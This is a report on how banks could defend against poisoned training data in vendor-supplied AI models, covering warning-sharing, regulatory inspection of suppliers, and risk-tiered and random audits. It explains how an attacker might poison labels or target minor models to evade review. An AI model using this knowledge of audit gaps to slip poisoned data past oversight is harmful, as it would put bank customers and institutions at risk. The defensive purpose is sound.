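When ten banks check data separately, a problem found by one bank protects the other nine only if that bank tells them about it. The bank could share the hash of a suspect batch through FS-ISAC without revealing any customer's data. If the batch was made for only one bank, a warning that identified the annotator's key could still help the vendor's other customers.

False alarms make it harder for banks to share warnings. If only 4% of a scanner's alarms are real, a bank that reported every one would mostly be accusing honest vendors, and its lawyers would object. Banks should therefore share a warning only after someone has examined the data, although other banks would keep using it in the meantime. The Consumer Bankers Association says existing confidentiality rules can make it difficult for banks and service providers to exchange risk information. Some banks might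 also do little checking themselves and wait for warnings from others. A small bank that kept no list of its datasets would not know whether a warning applied to it.

### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

Regulators could inspect the most important suppliers themselves. The UK has begun to do this with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Oversight was due to start on July 13, 2026, according to Wraight. In the UK survey, the three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships, so a few inspections can cover much of the market. An inspector with legal powers also doesn't have a bank's bargaining problem.

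But the same concentration means that a single failure could affect most banks at once, even with better inspection. The UK regime concerns resilience, and firms are still responsible for checking their own suppliers. It also suits data poisoning poorly, because data suppliers are less concentrated than cloud suppliers. In the UK regulators' 2024 survey, as summarized in CMS's *BoE/FCA*, the top three accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. Inspecting a few large companies could help with the base model, but the firm that sells labelled alerts would probably never be among them.

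US agencies have similar powers under the Bank Service Company Act. The Consumer Bankers Association does not recommend relying on them immediately, because agencies have too few examiners and it is unclear which technology companies the law covers. It suggests that vendors might cooperate more if agencies made clear they were prepared to use these powers. This would take few resources, though a threat that agencies never carried out would presumably lose its effect.

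### Stricter checks where a model can do most harm

The remaining option is to check most models less, which banks already want. Another Risk.net article, *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, reports their complaint. The Consumer Bankers Association objects that some examiners treat guidance as a checklist, so a small bank spends as much effort on a minor vendor as on a critical one. The OCC's November framework also supports matching controls to the consequences of failure.

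In the UK survey, firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly material. If the same share applied to the bank with 2,500 models, it would have 175 to check thoroughly, which at 25 hours each would take about 4,400 hours instead of 62,500 for all of them. However, outside suppliers provide more than half of the UK's highly material systems, so the bank would often have to apply its strictest checks to systems that it understands least and whose data it may not be able to see. For these systems, limiting what the model may do without a person could be more realistic than inspecting it. A tested fallback plan would also help, but Risk.net found that many banks do not document failure plans even for their highest-risk models.

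The bank should rate datasets as well as models. Labels bought for a minor internal tool may later be used for the alert model. If the bank checked them only as carefully as the tool required, poisoned examples could get into the alert model's data. A simple rule is to give each dataset the rating of the most important model that uses it, and to check the dataset again when that rating rises. The bank needs an up-to-date bill of materials to apply this rule.

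The bank could also check a random 5% of its other 2,325 models each year to deter attackers from targeting models it considers unimportant. This would take another 2,900 hours, and the whole programme would then need about four people instead of 35. An attacker who targeted a minor model would still have a 95% chance of avoiding the random check in any one year, so the bank would have to make sure that no minor model could move money, release customer data or close an alert by itself.
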